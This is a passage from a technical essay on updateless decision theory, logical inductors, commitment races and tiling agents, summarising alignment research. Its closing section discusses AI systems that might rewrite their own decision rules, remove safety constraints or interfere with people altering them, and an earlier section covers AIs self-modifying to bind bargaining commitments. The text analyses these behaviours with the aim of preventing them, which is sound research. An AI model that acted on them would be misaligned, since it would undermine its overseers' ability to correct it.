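|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take $10 if b = 0 and $5 if b = 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that makes decisions with a logical inductor learns to take the $10 almost every time. When b is 1, its action has no effect on what it would do if b were 0. When b is 0, it gains nothing from the prediction. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it. If the agent could commit before learning b, it would prefer always taking the $5 to its current behavior.

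Garrabrant thinks people face such problems all the time. Someone who has no secret may still decline to say so, even if this hurts her socially, because declining would then reveal nothing if she did have one. Poker depends on the same kind of reasoning.

### When the agent is more powerful than its predictor

In "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher described, extra computing power costs the agent money. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but she understands its decision theory and knows how much computing power it has. The agent can run a complete simulation of the predictor. It reasons as follows:

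1. It simulates the predictor and finds out what she predicted.
2. It gives that prediction a probability of 1. Conditioning on one-boxing or on two-boxing leaves this probability at 1.
3. Whatever the prediction was, two-boxing now pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, so she leaves box B empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows that it is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation would still treat the prediction as varying with its choice, so it would take one box and get $1,000,000.

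The agent loses the money at step 2 because it holds the simulation's result fixed while comparing the two acts. Running the simulation does no harm by itself, since an agent whose policy was to take one box whatever the simulation showed would find box B full. The result plays the same role as seeing into the box in the transparent Newcomb problem, but the agent computed it instead of observing it, so leaving observations out of the calculation doesn't help.

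The trouble depends on what the agent knows about the predictor, as an example with proof-based agents shows. One player reasons in PA and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The PA player can search much longer proofs. The predictor fills box B if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

Suppose the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA. The agent can't trace the predictor's long search, but it can prove that if it takes one box, PA proves that it does, and the predictor finds the proof. So it proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it takes one box. Now suppose the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC. The agent can trace her search to the end, but it can't prove that her axioms are sound. So it learns her prediction but can't prove that it is correct. It takes both boxes, ZFC proves this, and box B is empty.

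### Why the agent can't simply go back to its prior

The obvious remedy is to treat computation as UDT treats observation, so that the agent chooses using the probabilities it had before it did the mathematics. But a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, because the traders have had no time to correct them, and Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible".

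In the mugging, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of an odd digit is above 1/11. If an early market happened to give "the digit is odd" a probability of 5%, the agent would refuse to pay, even though the digit is as good as a fair coin. If the same market gave 30% to an absurd falsehood about arithmetic, the agent would pay for benefits that exist only if the falsehood is true. A logical inductor's beliefs are guaranteed to improve in the long run, but that doesn't help an agent that keeps using the early ones.

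A prior can also reflect too little knowledge without being unreasonable. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, part of Diffractor's series on UDT, compares two offers. In one, Omega says it didn't know the parity of the trillionth digit of pi when it made its commitment, and the digit turns out to be even. In the other, Omega says the same about the third digit, which is a 4. Paying seems reasonable in the first case and silly in the second, but the boundary between such cases is hard to locate. Someone who knows six digits today might want to commit to paying even on digits she later memorises.

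One reader of that post replies that the difficulty of the calculation doesn't matter, only whether you trust Omega not to have done it beforehand. Trust does matter, because if Omega makes offers only about digits it already knows to be even, a policy of paying costs $10 and never wins anything. But the third digit isn't a good bet even if Omega is honest and ignorant. The agent knew that digit before it heard of the offer, so it wouldn't have wanted to commit to paying at any point after hearing of it.

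In the 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, Demski still counts the choice of prior as one of the main philosophical questions for anyone who accepts UDT. He gives the example of which mathematical truths the prior should include.

Demski and colleagues would like the agent to treat mathematical evidence as UDT treats demonstration flips of Omega's coin, acting as if it had updated except where it has a good reason not to. A bad prior would then do less damage. But the analysis of the coin flips divides the agent's expected utility into one branch for each possible observation, and it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent has only been thinking. A list of the propositions it has learned doesn't fully explain how its probabilities have changed, because its knowledge also includes all the partial inferences it has drawn.

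They therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy becomes a function from belief states to actions. On any given day, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many sentences. Suppose it has priced 1,000, none longer than 50 characters. A sentence describing this belief state must list all 1,000 with their prices, so it runs to thousands of characters, and the inductor has not priced it. But to compare policies by its prior, the agent needs a probability for each belief state it might later reach, and the descriptions of those states are even longer.

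### Averaging over a sequence of problems

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* avoids the need for a prior. In it, Demski assumes that the problem of logical counterfactuals has been solved, so the agent can reliably work out what it would have earned by acting differently. This doesn't settle the mugging by itself, because if the digit is even, a correct counterfactual leaves it even, and paying still earns nothing.

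Demski's agent faces an infinite sequence of problems and has a finite list of strategies. In each round, it works out the average payoff that each strategy would have earned over the rounds so far. It switches strategies only if another strategy's average is higher than its current one's by more than a small margin ε. The margin stops it from alternating forever between strategies that are almost equally good.

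In a sequence of muggings over successive digits of pi, about half of the first 1,000 digits are even. Always paying loses about $5,000 on the even digits and wins about $50,000 on the odd ones, an average net gain of $45 a round. Refusing earns nothing. The agent therefore pays, even in rounds where it has already computed the digit. One commenter says the averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty. Demski compares this to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence you have reached.

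Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy on its list, provided that every average converges and that early mistakes eventually stop mattering. If a single early decision affects every later round, the agent ignores those effects when it chooses.

The sequence now plays the role of the prior and is just as arbitrary. If we leave out every round in which the digit is odd, always paying averages −$10, so the agent refuses, even though Omega makes the same request in the same world. Demski suggests choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise, but doesn't expect to find a universal one. The method also depends on the assumed counterfactuals, and Demski doubts that anyone can remove either that assumption or the limit to finitely many strategies.

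### Choosing the policy at an early stage of thought

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* drops the sequence and uses two stages of the same logical inductor. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and feeds the new prices to that program.

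If the early stage can't compute Omega's digit, it puts the probability of an odd digit near one half and chooses a policy of paying. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the early stage must be short enough for the predictor to work out which policy it selects. If the predictor fills box B only when she is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the early stage can choose a policy of one-boxing slightly more than 95% of the time. If she instead puts in money in proportion to her confidence, the early stage chooses to one-box every time.

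The same essay describes an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers. The creator reads the agent's code and runs it only if he predicts that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that reasons "I exist, so I have already passed the inspection" won't plant them, so the creator never runs it. Policy selection handles this case if, at the early stage, the agent doesn't yet know that it exists. But a designer may well give the inductor axioms about the agent or data from its sensors, and the agent could then infer its existence before choosing a policy.

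Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick". The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs but before it learns the fact it should ignore, and Demski has no principled way to find that point. To pay on digits that are easier to compute, the agent must choose earlier, when it knows less and has to take crazier possibilities seriously. The supporting arguments also concern only the long run, which takes longer to reach if the agent chooses earlier.

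The early stage has to grow as the agent faces later problems, or its beliefs would never become reliable. Demski is therefore fairly sure that policy selection fails on Troll Bridge. However slowly the early stage grows, it eventually finds the short proof that crossing ends badly, and from then on the agent chooses policies that don't cross the bridge.

### Why universal inductors already know the digit

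Garrabrant tried to build a prior that an agent could properly return to. *Universal Inductors* recasts logical induction as a sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings, aiming to make UDT logically updateless. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that has not seen any theorems. If each bit stands for the truth value of a sentence, a string represents a complete assignment of truth values. The agent can condition on theorems as it would on observations, or choose not to.

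This suggests an agent with two parts, one of which proves theorems. The other uses the universal inductor to choose a policy that assigns an action to every possible output of the theorem prover, and it makes this choice without using the actual output. This design looks like UDT with theorems in place of observations.

The design fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory is true, whereas the agent needs to be uncertain about the results of computations. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of pi, but a program that also flips the millionth digit has to specify its position, which takes about 20 extra bits. If each extra bit halves a string's probability, the true string is about a million times as likely as the altered one. So once a universal inductor has run for long enough and seen enough of the opening digits, it is nearly certain of the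 millionth, even if nobody has told it that the axioms of PA are true. The prior therefore already contains a fact that the agent was supposed to be ignorant of.

Such an agent doesn't always refuse to pay. If the digit favours it, the agent is almost certain that Omega won't ask it for money, so a policy of paying when asked costs almost nothing and may earn the prize. If the digit is against it, the agent expects that a policy of paying would only lose money, so it adopts a policy of refusing. Winning the prize in the first case and paying nothing in the second would be ideal, but the agent gets the prize only if Omega is fooled. Omega could instead reason that if the digit had gone the other way, the agent would have known that too and refused.

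Omega's conclusion depends on how it imagines a different digit of pi. The traders inside the inductor may compute pi by standard formulas, by random sampling or through encrypted calculations. If Omega changes only the calculations it recognises, the remaining traders still compute the true digit. Omega could then treat two agents with the same policy differently because they do arithmetic differently.

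### Questions put to an earlier self

Diffractor keeps the early beliefs but changes how the agent consults them. A later self may need its earlier self's opinion on any of a huge number of situations, too many for the earlier self to have listed, so the early beliefs should be an algorithm that can answer new questions as they arrive. The danger is that long questions will give the early self enough thinking time to work out what it was not supposed to know.

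Diffractor proposes giving the early self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The number one trillion has 13 digits and one quadrillion has 16, so a question about the quadrillionth digit of pi gets only slightly more time than one about the trillionth. The early self can't compute either digit in that time, so the agent pays. The early self does have time to see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent refuses a bet on that number's parity. If Omega specifies the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" for months, the agent can compute the digit in about the time Omega takes to speak, and it keeps its money. Under this rule, the agent's choice depends on how Omega words the problem, which Diffractor accepts as fair.

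Ordinary logical inductors can't answer questions one at a time, because the price of each sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where sentences of length n live on floor n. Traders carry money up from the ground floor and bet as they go. When they bet on a sentence, they may look only at prices on the same floor or lower, from the same day or earlier. The market can then price any one sentence using only a finite number of other prices, and it can check that no trader has overspent.

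The restriction stops traders from using long sentences to correct the price of a short one, even when the long sentences show that the price is wrong. This blocks one argument Diffractor wanted to make for why an agent would choose to adopt the new algorithm. Prices on very high floors are also unreliable. To be sure of not losing its money on the way up, a trader has to leave some behind as it climbs. Beyond some floor it has almost nothing left to bet, and a more patient trader can set absurd prices there. Diffractor concludes that early beliefs about extremely long sentences will unavoidably be garbage. The agent should ignore its early self where that self expects the decision to have no effect on it.

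This works only if the early self doesn't exaggerate its stake in distant situations. At present it can, because a trader can push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent, and so claim that a decision in some remote situation matters a great deal. Diffractor thinks an auction could prevent this by making traders put substantial money behind such claims, but hasn't worked out how to build one into the market.

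### Treating a day's thinking as an observation

In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski proposed extra rationality conditions for logical inductors that let them define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues say this version was not very good and didn't lead to a proof that such an agent would keep its own decision rule. Their newer proposal includes Bayesian logical induction, an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that addresses the problem of size.

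Eisenstat starts from a logical inductor Q whose prices obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". On each day, some sentences are "small", meaning that the market sets their prices, and the rest are "large". Eisenstat can choose any prices for the large sentences, because nobody trades them and no choice can make the market exploitable. A sentence such as "tomorrow's price list is L", where L spells out every price, is always large. Rounding the prices keeps the number of possible lists finite.

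The new inductor, P, has to meet four conditions:

1. For small sentences, P uses Q's prices, suitably rounded.
2. Given that a future price list is L, P gives every sentence the price it has in L.
3. Given several future price lists, P uses the latest.
4. Today's price of a sentence is the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is.

For a sentence φ on day n − 1, the last condition is

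Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_L Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = L) · L(φ).

Suppose "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today, and its price on tomorrow's list will be either 90 cents or 10 cents. The equation holds if each list has probability one half, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Tomorrow, the agent learns which list is correct. By the second condition, its new prices are exactly what it gets by conditioning today's prices on that list. A day of thinking is therefore an ordinary Bayesian update with the price list as the observation, so UDT can define a policy as a function from price lists to actions. If tomorrow's list will settle whether Omega's digit is even or odd, with equal probability, then the policy of paying when the digit is even is worth $45 by today's prices, just as it was with a coin.

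The four conditions don't guarantee sensible probabilities for the lists. P also satisfies them if it assigns probability 1 to tomorrow's list being identical to today's. In the example, the equation then becomes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the prices do change, the agent can't condition on the new list, because it gave that list probability zero. This assignment also conflicts with the agent's small beliefs, because a logical inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further conditions. They also sketch a version without rounding, which replaces the sum with an integral over all possible price lists and weights each list by the probability that tomorrow's true list falls very close to it.

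Besides assigning probabilities to price lists, UDT must estimate what follows from "my policy responds to price list L with action a", which is another large sentence. The agent may have learned from small sentences that paying Omega costs $10, but nothing yet ensures that it will apply this when the supposition describes an entire belief state.

Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions to close this gap. The first, due to Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a general claim as strongly as the claim itself, however long the instance is. If it believes that paying costs $10 in every belief state, it should believe this about L. The second is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work for an agent with unfinished mathematics, but they have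 no proof. Even then, the agent would be choosing by an early set of prices, and none of these conditions makes those prices a good guide to arithmetic.

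## Deciding how much the agent should update

Even with a working method for making an agent choose according to its early beliefs, a designer would have to decide how early those beliefs should be and which later discoveries the agent may act on. An agent that ignores a discovery keeps the benefit of any commitment it would have made beforehand, but using the discovery would let it respond to situations that its early beliefs described badly or left out.

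### Why the agent can't have both benefits

Free information is normally harmless. An agent about to bet on a digit of pi does at least as well on average if it computes the digit first, because it can still place the bet it would have placed without computing it. The mugging with a digit of pi is an exception, because Omega's behaviour depends on how the agent will use the answer.

An updateless agent can still study as much as it likes, but its prior determines which of the things it learns will affect its actions. If the prior is wrong about that, later study won't correct the mistake.

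An agent that learns everything first and then decides which facts to act on must still choose which beliefs to use for that decision. Suppose it learns that Omega's digit is even and considers whether to ignore this. It will refuse to pay if it decides using its current beliefs, while using its earlier beliefs would make it updateless again. A compromise has to update on some facts and not others, and the best way to choose them depends on the prior.

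### Commitment races

Counterfactual mugging is contrived, but bargaining raises the same difficulty. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose a driver who keeps going loses nothing if the other swerves and 10 if they crash, while a driver who swerves loses 1 if the other keeps going.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that in a game of Chicken the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to commit before the other does. A driver who works out by pure reasoning that the other has committed is in the same position as one who saw the wheel thrown out, so "before" needn't refer to clock time, and thinking about an opponent is itself risky.

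An agent that thinks there is a 5% chance that its opponent has already committed expects to lose 0.5 by committing now and would lose 1 by swerving, so it commits. If the opponent reasons the same way, they crash and lose 10 each. A little more thought might have shown each agent the danger, but each had a reason to commit before thinking further.

Commitments can also conflict when both seem fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullying, but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $10 to divide and the Nash system can take at most $5. The Nash solution gives each side $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side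 two thirds of its maximum, which is $3.33 for the Nash system and $6.67 for the other. If each insists on the share its own solution gives it, together they demand $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

One might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has become wise, and that software, unlike people, can bind itself by changing its own code. Kokotajlo isn't sure the problem is a big one, but recalls resolving to be updateless on first hearing of the idea and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

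Updateless agents can have the same problem as agents that race to commit, even though they never have to bind themselves. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once. Two updateless agents whose priors give a 5% chance to a stubborn opponent will both choose the policy of keeping going, and will crash as the others did. UDT guarantees only that each agent's policy is best by its own prior, not that the priors agree. An FDT agent whose graph starts from the same 5% is no safer.

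Some current work tries to reduce the harm from such failures instead of preventing them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off if all adopt them. For example, two drivers who would play Chicken the same way with or without softer bumpers would both gain by fitting them. The agenda includes testing how current AI systems handle such proposals and studying what might leave an agent unable to accept them later.

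### Three places to draw the line

An agent that updates on everything chooses the best action for the world it observes. In Chicken, if it learns that the other driver will keep going, it swerves and loses only 1. It also corrects mistaken beliefs as soon as it has evidence against them. But others can take advantage of how it updates, since an opponent who knows that the agent will swerve has an incentive to keep going. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and gets left in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker.

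An agent that updates on nothing avoids all of these losses if its prior is good. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes what can happen if it isn't. Suppose the prior gives a one-in-a-million probability to a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and pay $1 billion to anyone whose policy everywhere is to update. A policy of refusing to pay Omega on Earth is then worth $1,000 in expectation, compared with about $45 for paying. The agent refuses, and would still refuse after a century on Earth without meeting a lizard. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and that a broad prior will contain many possibilities like this one.

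The third proposal is to update on computations but not on observations. A commenter on Demski's essay favours this division, in which the agent relies on its prior about physics but learns about logic. The agent then never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the designer doesn't need to find early mathematical beliefs that are good enough to keep. The agent still pays when Omega tosses an ordinary coin.

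| What the agent updates on | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a digit it has computed | Lizard World in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Refuses | Refuses | Soon ignores the lizards |
| Nothing | Pays | Pays | Obeys the lizards forever |
| Computations only | Pays | Refuses | Obeys the lizards forever |

How much the third agent loses depends on how often it meets problems like the mugging with a digit. Such muggings are probably rare, but an opponent can put the agent in a similar position by committing early and letting the agent work out that the opponent has committed. The agent then gives way. It could try to protect itself by making its own commitment, but it would have to do so before thinking much, which restarts the race to commit first.

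The boundary between computation and observation is also hard to draw. The agent has done a computation if it runs a program that prints Omega's digit, but it has made an observation if it reads the digit from someone else's screen. It would refuse to pay in one case and pay in the other, although it knows the same thing in both.

### Dai's later doubts

By 2023, fourteen years after proposing UDT, Wei Dai was unsure that it was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) says that the theory had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and that nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open. One of them is that commitment races extend to what agents learn by reasoning. The obvious remedy, logical updatelessness, is hard to make work.

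Other problems concern what UDT assumes about the agent. It assumes that the agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which humans don't. It also evaluates whole worlds, so it can't represent an agent's special concern for itself. Someone who is about to be copied may want both copies to share a reward, yet each copy may later want all of it. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent has no such selfish values, but people seem to have them.

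In another of Dai's puzzles, most agents in a population follow UDT and a few follow CDT. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows which theory anyone else follows. Suppose 90% follow UDT, and the payoffs are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The UDT agents cooperate and get 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, while the CDT agents defect and get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the UDT agents all defected, everyone would get 1, so they are right to cooperate. But a CDT agent that switched to UDT would get about 1 less per game. Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT, which is that agents with other theories would want to become more like UDT agents.

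One reader answered that it always helps to be mistaken for someone whose choice is linked to your opponent's. Another thought that the smaller group has the advantage. Dai replied that the situation isn't symmetrical, because a lone UDT agent among CDT agents does no better than they do. That seems right, but it shows only that the best decision theory to have depends on which other agents are present.

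In a third reply, a commenter argued that no theory could do best against every opponent. Any sensible agent swerves when it plays Chicken against a rock, so the rock always wins. Two copies of an ideal agent must get equal results on average, so neither can always win. The rock therefore does better against the ideal agent than a copy of that agent would. Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory. The commenter also proposed agents that start by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what it demands. How quickly each agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior, which the commenter considers subjective. Dai would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

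### Revising the prior

A prior can be wrong because it gives a possibility the wrong probability, or because it leaves out a possibility the agent never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with the second error. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had thought of that possibility then. It then switches to the best policy under this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent keeps its original policy.

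Their example is a game of Chicken against a predictor who moves first. The predictor foresees Alice's policy and makes the best reply to it. If her policy is to keep going whatever the predictor does, the predictor swerves and she loses nothing, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees the predictor keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and never swerve.

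Let p be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to crazy predictors. A policy of never swerving is worth −10p, because she crashes only into crazy predictors. A policy of swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1, because ordinary predictors will then keep going too. So she swerves if p is above 1/10. For example, if she thinks both types deserved equal probability, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves.

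Alice has used the predictor's move only to notice a possibility she had missed, and hasn't updated on the move itself. If she had, she would swerve whatever p was, because she would be certain to crash if she kept going. With p at 5%, an open-minded Alice keeps going and crashes, as a closed-minded Alice would.

Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. An ordinary predictor can keep going just to make her think of crazy predictors, knowing that she will then swerve. She loses 1 to this predictor, while a closed-minded Alice would lose nothing. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that declines to revise its policy whenever revising would let it be exploited this way. That agent keeps going and crashes into every crazy predictor. They prefer the exploitable agent because it does better according to the prior that Alice now endorses, and they show that an agent can't always be both open-minded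 and unexploitable.

They leave open how Alice should arrive at p. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, a new possibility shouldn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. If an agent holds two hypotheses at 60% and 40% and then gives half its probability to a third, the old two fall to 30% and 20%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get, and it fails when the discovery is evidence for one old hypothesis over another. *Awareness revision and belief extension* suggests that the agent should work out how its old propositions correspond to its new ones before assigning probabilities. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the originators of open-minded updatelessness adds that an agent might also revise its prior after reflecting on what makes a prior good.

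In his essay, Demski considers letting the agent update on ordinary evidence too, after a delay. Under a condition called Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. Suppose the delay is a year. If Omega asks for payment every week over the same coin toss, the agent pays for about a year and then stops, because its year-old beliefs by then include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its year-old beliefs never include that week's result. The agent also stops obeying the lizards once its year-old beliefs have largely ruled them out.

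But before the single toss, this agent would have preferred to commit to paying forever, so it has a reason to make itself more updateless. Demski offers the condition as an illustration, without endorsing it as a rule of rationality. When Demski wrote the essay in 2024, nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep its own rule either. Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of that kind in 2025.

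A strict Bayesian will ask why an agent should distrust its prior, which is by definition its best description of the world. Demski answers that people often trust beliefs they can't spell out, such as those of a better-informed friend or their own future selves. Suppose we knew exactly what humans value and only had to choose a prior for a UDT machine. A very broad prior would include the lizards, and a very well-informed one would make the machine turn down deals that we would endorse. The natural choice is our own prior, but nobody can write it down, so the machine would have to learn it, and we would want the machine to update on what it learned.

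### Rainbows and puppies

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) illustrates this worry with a numerical example. A designer has narrowed human values down to two possibilities, each with probability one half. In rainbow world, people value only rainbows, and filling the universe with them is worth 100. In puppy world, people value only puppies, which are harder to make, and filling the universe with them is worth 90. A superintelligent machine can tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

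Under the prior, making whatever people turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. A UDT machine therefore chooses the first policy, so its actions depend on the evidence even though it never updates its prior.

Now suppose that each value hypothesis also covers what happens in the other world. If people value puppies, they value puppies in rainbow world as much as in their own. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. People can have such values without believing that the other world exists. They might run a detailed simulation of it, or care about mathematical structures that describe it. If people value rainbows, a policy of always making them is then worth 200, because they value the rainbows made in both worlds.

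| Policy | Values cover one world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people in each world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people in each world don't value | 0 | 95 |

The UDT machine now always makes rainbows. If people value puppies, it finds this out in three seconds and makes rainbows anyway. Giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero would avoid the problem, but human values may well be nosy.

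### Bargaining from the updateful policy

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If the talks fail, the machine follows the policy that an updateful agent would choose. Let E_h(π) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis h is true, and let π₀ be the updateful policy. Geometric UDT chooses

argmax over π of Π_h [E_h(π) − E_h(π₀)],

where Π_h means the product over all the hypotheses. This is the Nash bargaining solution. It has to exclude any policy that is worse than π₀ by some hypothesis. Otherwise, as a commenter notes, a policy that loses 50 by each of two hypotheses would score (−50) × (−50) = 2,500 and beat an honest compromise.

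In the nosy version, the updateful policy is to make whatever people in each world value. This policy is worth 100 if rainbows are the true value and 90 if puppies are. Always making rainbows would be worth 200 in the first case but 0 in the second, so the rule excludes it.

No trade improves on the updateful policy here either. Let s be the share of rainbow world that the machine fills with rainbows plus the share of puppy world that it fills with rainbows, so that s lies between 0 and 2. A policy is worth 100s if rainbows are the true value and 90(2 − s) if puppies are. The updateful policy has s = 1, and changing s in either direction makes the policy worth less under one of the two hypotheses. Every policy with s = 1 is worth the same under each hypothesis, including the perverse one of making rainbows in puppy world and puppies in rainbow world. The formula therefore prevents the disaster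 but doesn't favour the evidence-following policy over its opposite.

A trade would be possible if the worlds differed in how much of each thing they could produce. Suppose puppy world could produce twice as many rainbows as rainbow world, and rainbow world twice as many puppies as puppy world. Swapping would be worth 200 by the rainbow hypothesis and 180 by the puppy hypothesis, gains of 100 and 90, so Geometric UDT would choose to swap.

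Demski describes the method as replacing the agent's honest prior with a "fair" one. If no alternative to a policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another, that policy is the best one under some prior. In the nosy example, the fair prior assigns rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47.4%, which makes all the policies worth the same. The honest prior assigns 50%, and that small difference is enough to make ordinary UDT ignore puppies completely.

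The agent's choice also depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails in counterfactual mugging count as separate hypotheses, the updateful policy is to refuse, and paying would leave the agent $10 worse off under the heads hypothesis. Geometric UDT therefore refuses, giving up the behaviour that motivated UDT. If each hypothesis instead includes both sides of the coin, paying has an expected value of $45 under every hypothesis, and the agent pays. Demski also suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the result depend less on how finely the designer divides them.

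The choice of fallback also affects how often the agent pays. In a rough calculation from 2024, Demski gave each side of the coin $500 and a fallback of $0. Omega asks one side for $100 up to five times and pays the other side $10,000 each time the agent agrees. Agreeing twice leaves the paying side with $300 and the other with $20,500, the amounts with the highest product. If the fallback were the updateful policy, it would be worth the $500 each side could keep, and the agent would never pay.

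### Objections to the bargain

One commenter thinks the machine should always make rainbows. If people are confident that their values apply equally to both worlds, whatever those values are, the commenter argues, there is no point in finding out which world this is. The machine should then make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski agrees if the even odds describe a preference for both products. But if they describe uncertainty about what people truly value, Demski wants the option that is better by the true values. Geometric UDT never does worse than the updateful policy by those values, but if people do value rainbows, it is worth only 100, while always making rainbows is worth 200. Geometric UDT gives up a higher average for a guarantee against getting nothing, and someone who fully accepts the nosy hypotheses and the prior has no obvious reason to make that trade.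 The case for the guarantee is stronger if the designer doubts the prior, since moving 3% of the probability from rainbows to puppies would make UDT fill both worlds with puppies.

Demski raises the other main objection in the essay itself. Suppose two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that whatever is good under one is equally bad under the other. Any policy that avoids a loss under both must then gain nothing under either. If such a policy would gain 10 under a third hypothesis, the product of the gains would be 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the updateful policy, so the agent has no reason to choose it.

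The nosy rainbow and puppy hypotheses are already opposed in this way, since a policy that scores higher under one scores lower under the other. Machine learning methods often consider such a wide range of utility functions that each has its opposite, and then no policy is better than the updateful one under all of them. Demski suggests requiring a policy to be better only under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but has not worked out how to choose the coalition.

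## Checking that the agent would keep its own decision rule

An agent that can edit its own code may not keep the decision rule its designer chose. If it expects another rule to serve its goals better, it has a reason to switch. Once it switches, whatever the designer established about the old rule no longer applies to it. Checking for this matters even if the agent is never supposed to edit itself. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) argues that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and have to keep denying it the chance.

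A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, as a tile repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues define this through trust. One stage of an agent trusts a later stage if, given a specified list of possible modifications, the earlier stage would not prefer to modify the later one. The same definition applies between people and machines. People can trust an AI design if they would have no reason to want different decisions from it, and an AI system that trusts people would not want to interfere when they decide to alter it.

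CDT fails the test on the day before Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor will read the agent's code tomorrow. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, the rewrite causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and the agent can expect $990,000. CDT therefore recommends that the agent replace CDT with another rule. The new rule takes one box if the predictor reads the code after the rewrite, but two if the predictor read it before, because the rewrite can't affect an earlier reading. This differs from FDT, which takes one box in both cases.

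A UDT agent should have less need to rewrite itself, because it already acts as it would have committed to act. This intuition did not become a theorem until 2025, and much of the difficulty is in specifying what an agent can know about its own later choices.

### Successors that need a proof of safety

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. In the most straightforward design, an agent that must prove its successor safe can't approve even an exact copy of itself, a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

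*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) explains the obstacle with a puzzle adapted from Slepnev. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. A program is "good" if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design, Bot 1, takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good.

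Bot 1 accepts a copy of itself only if PA proves that Bot 1 is good. Suppose PA does.

1. PA then proves, for every program Y, "if PA proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
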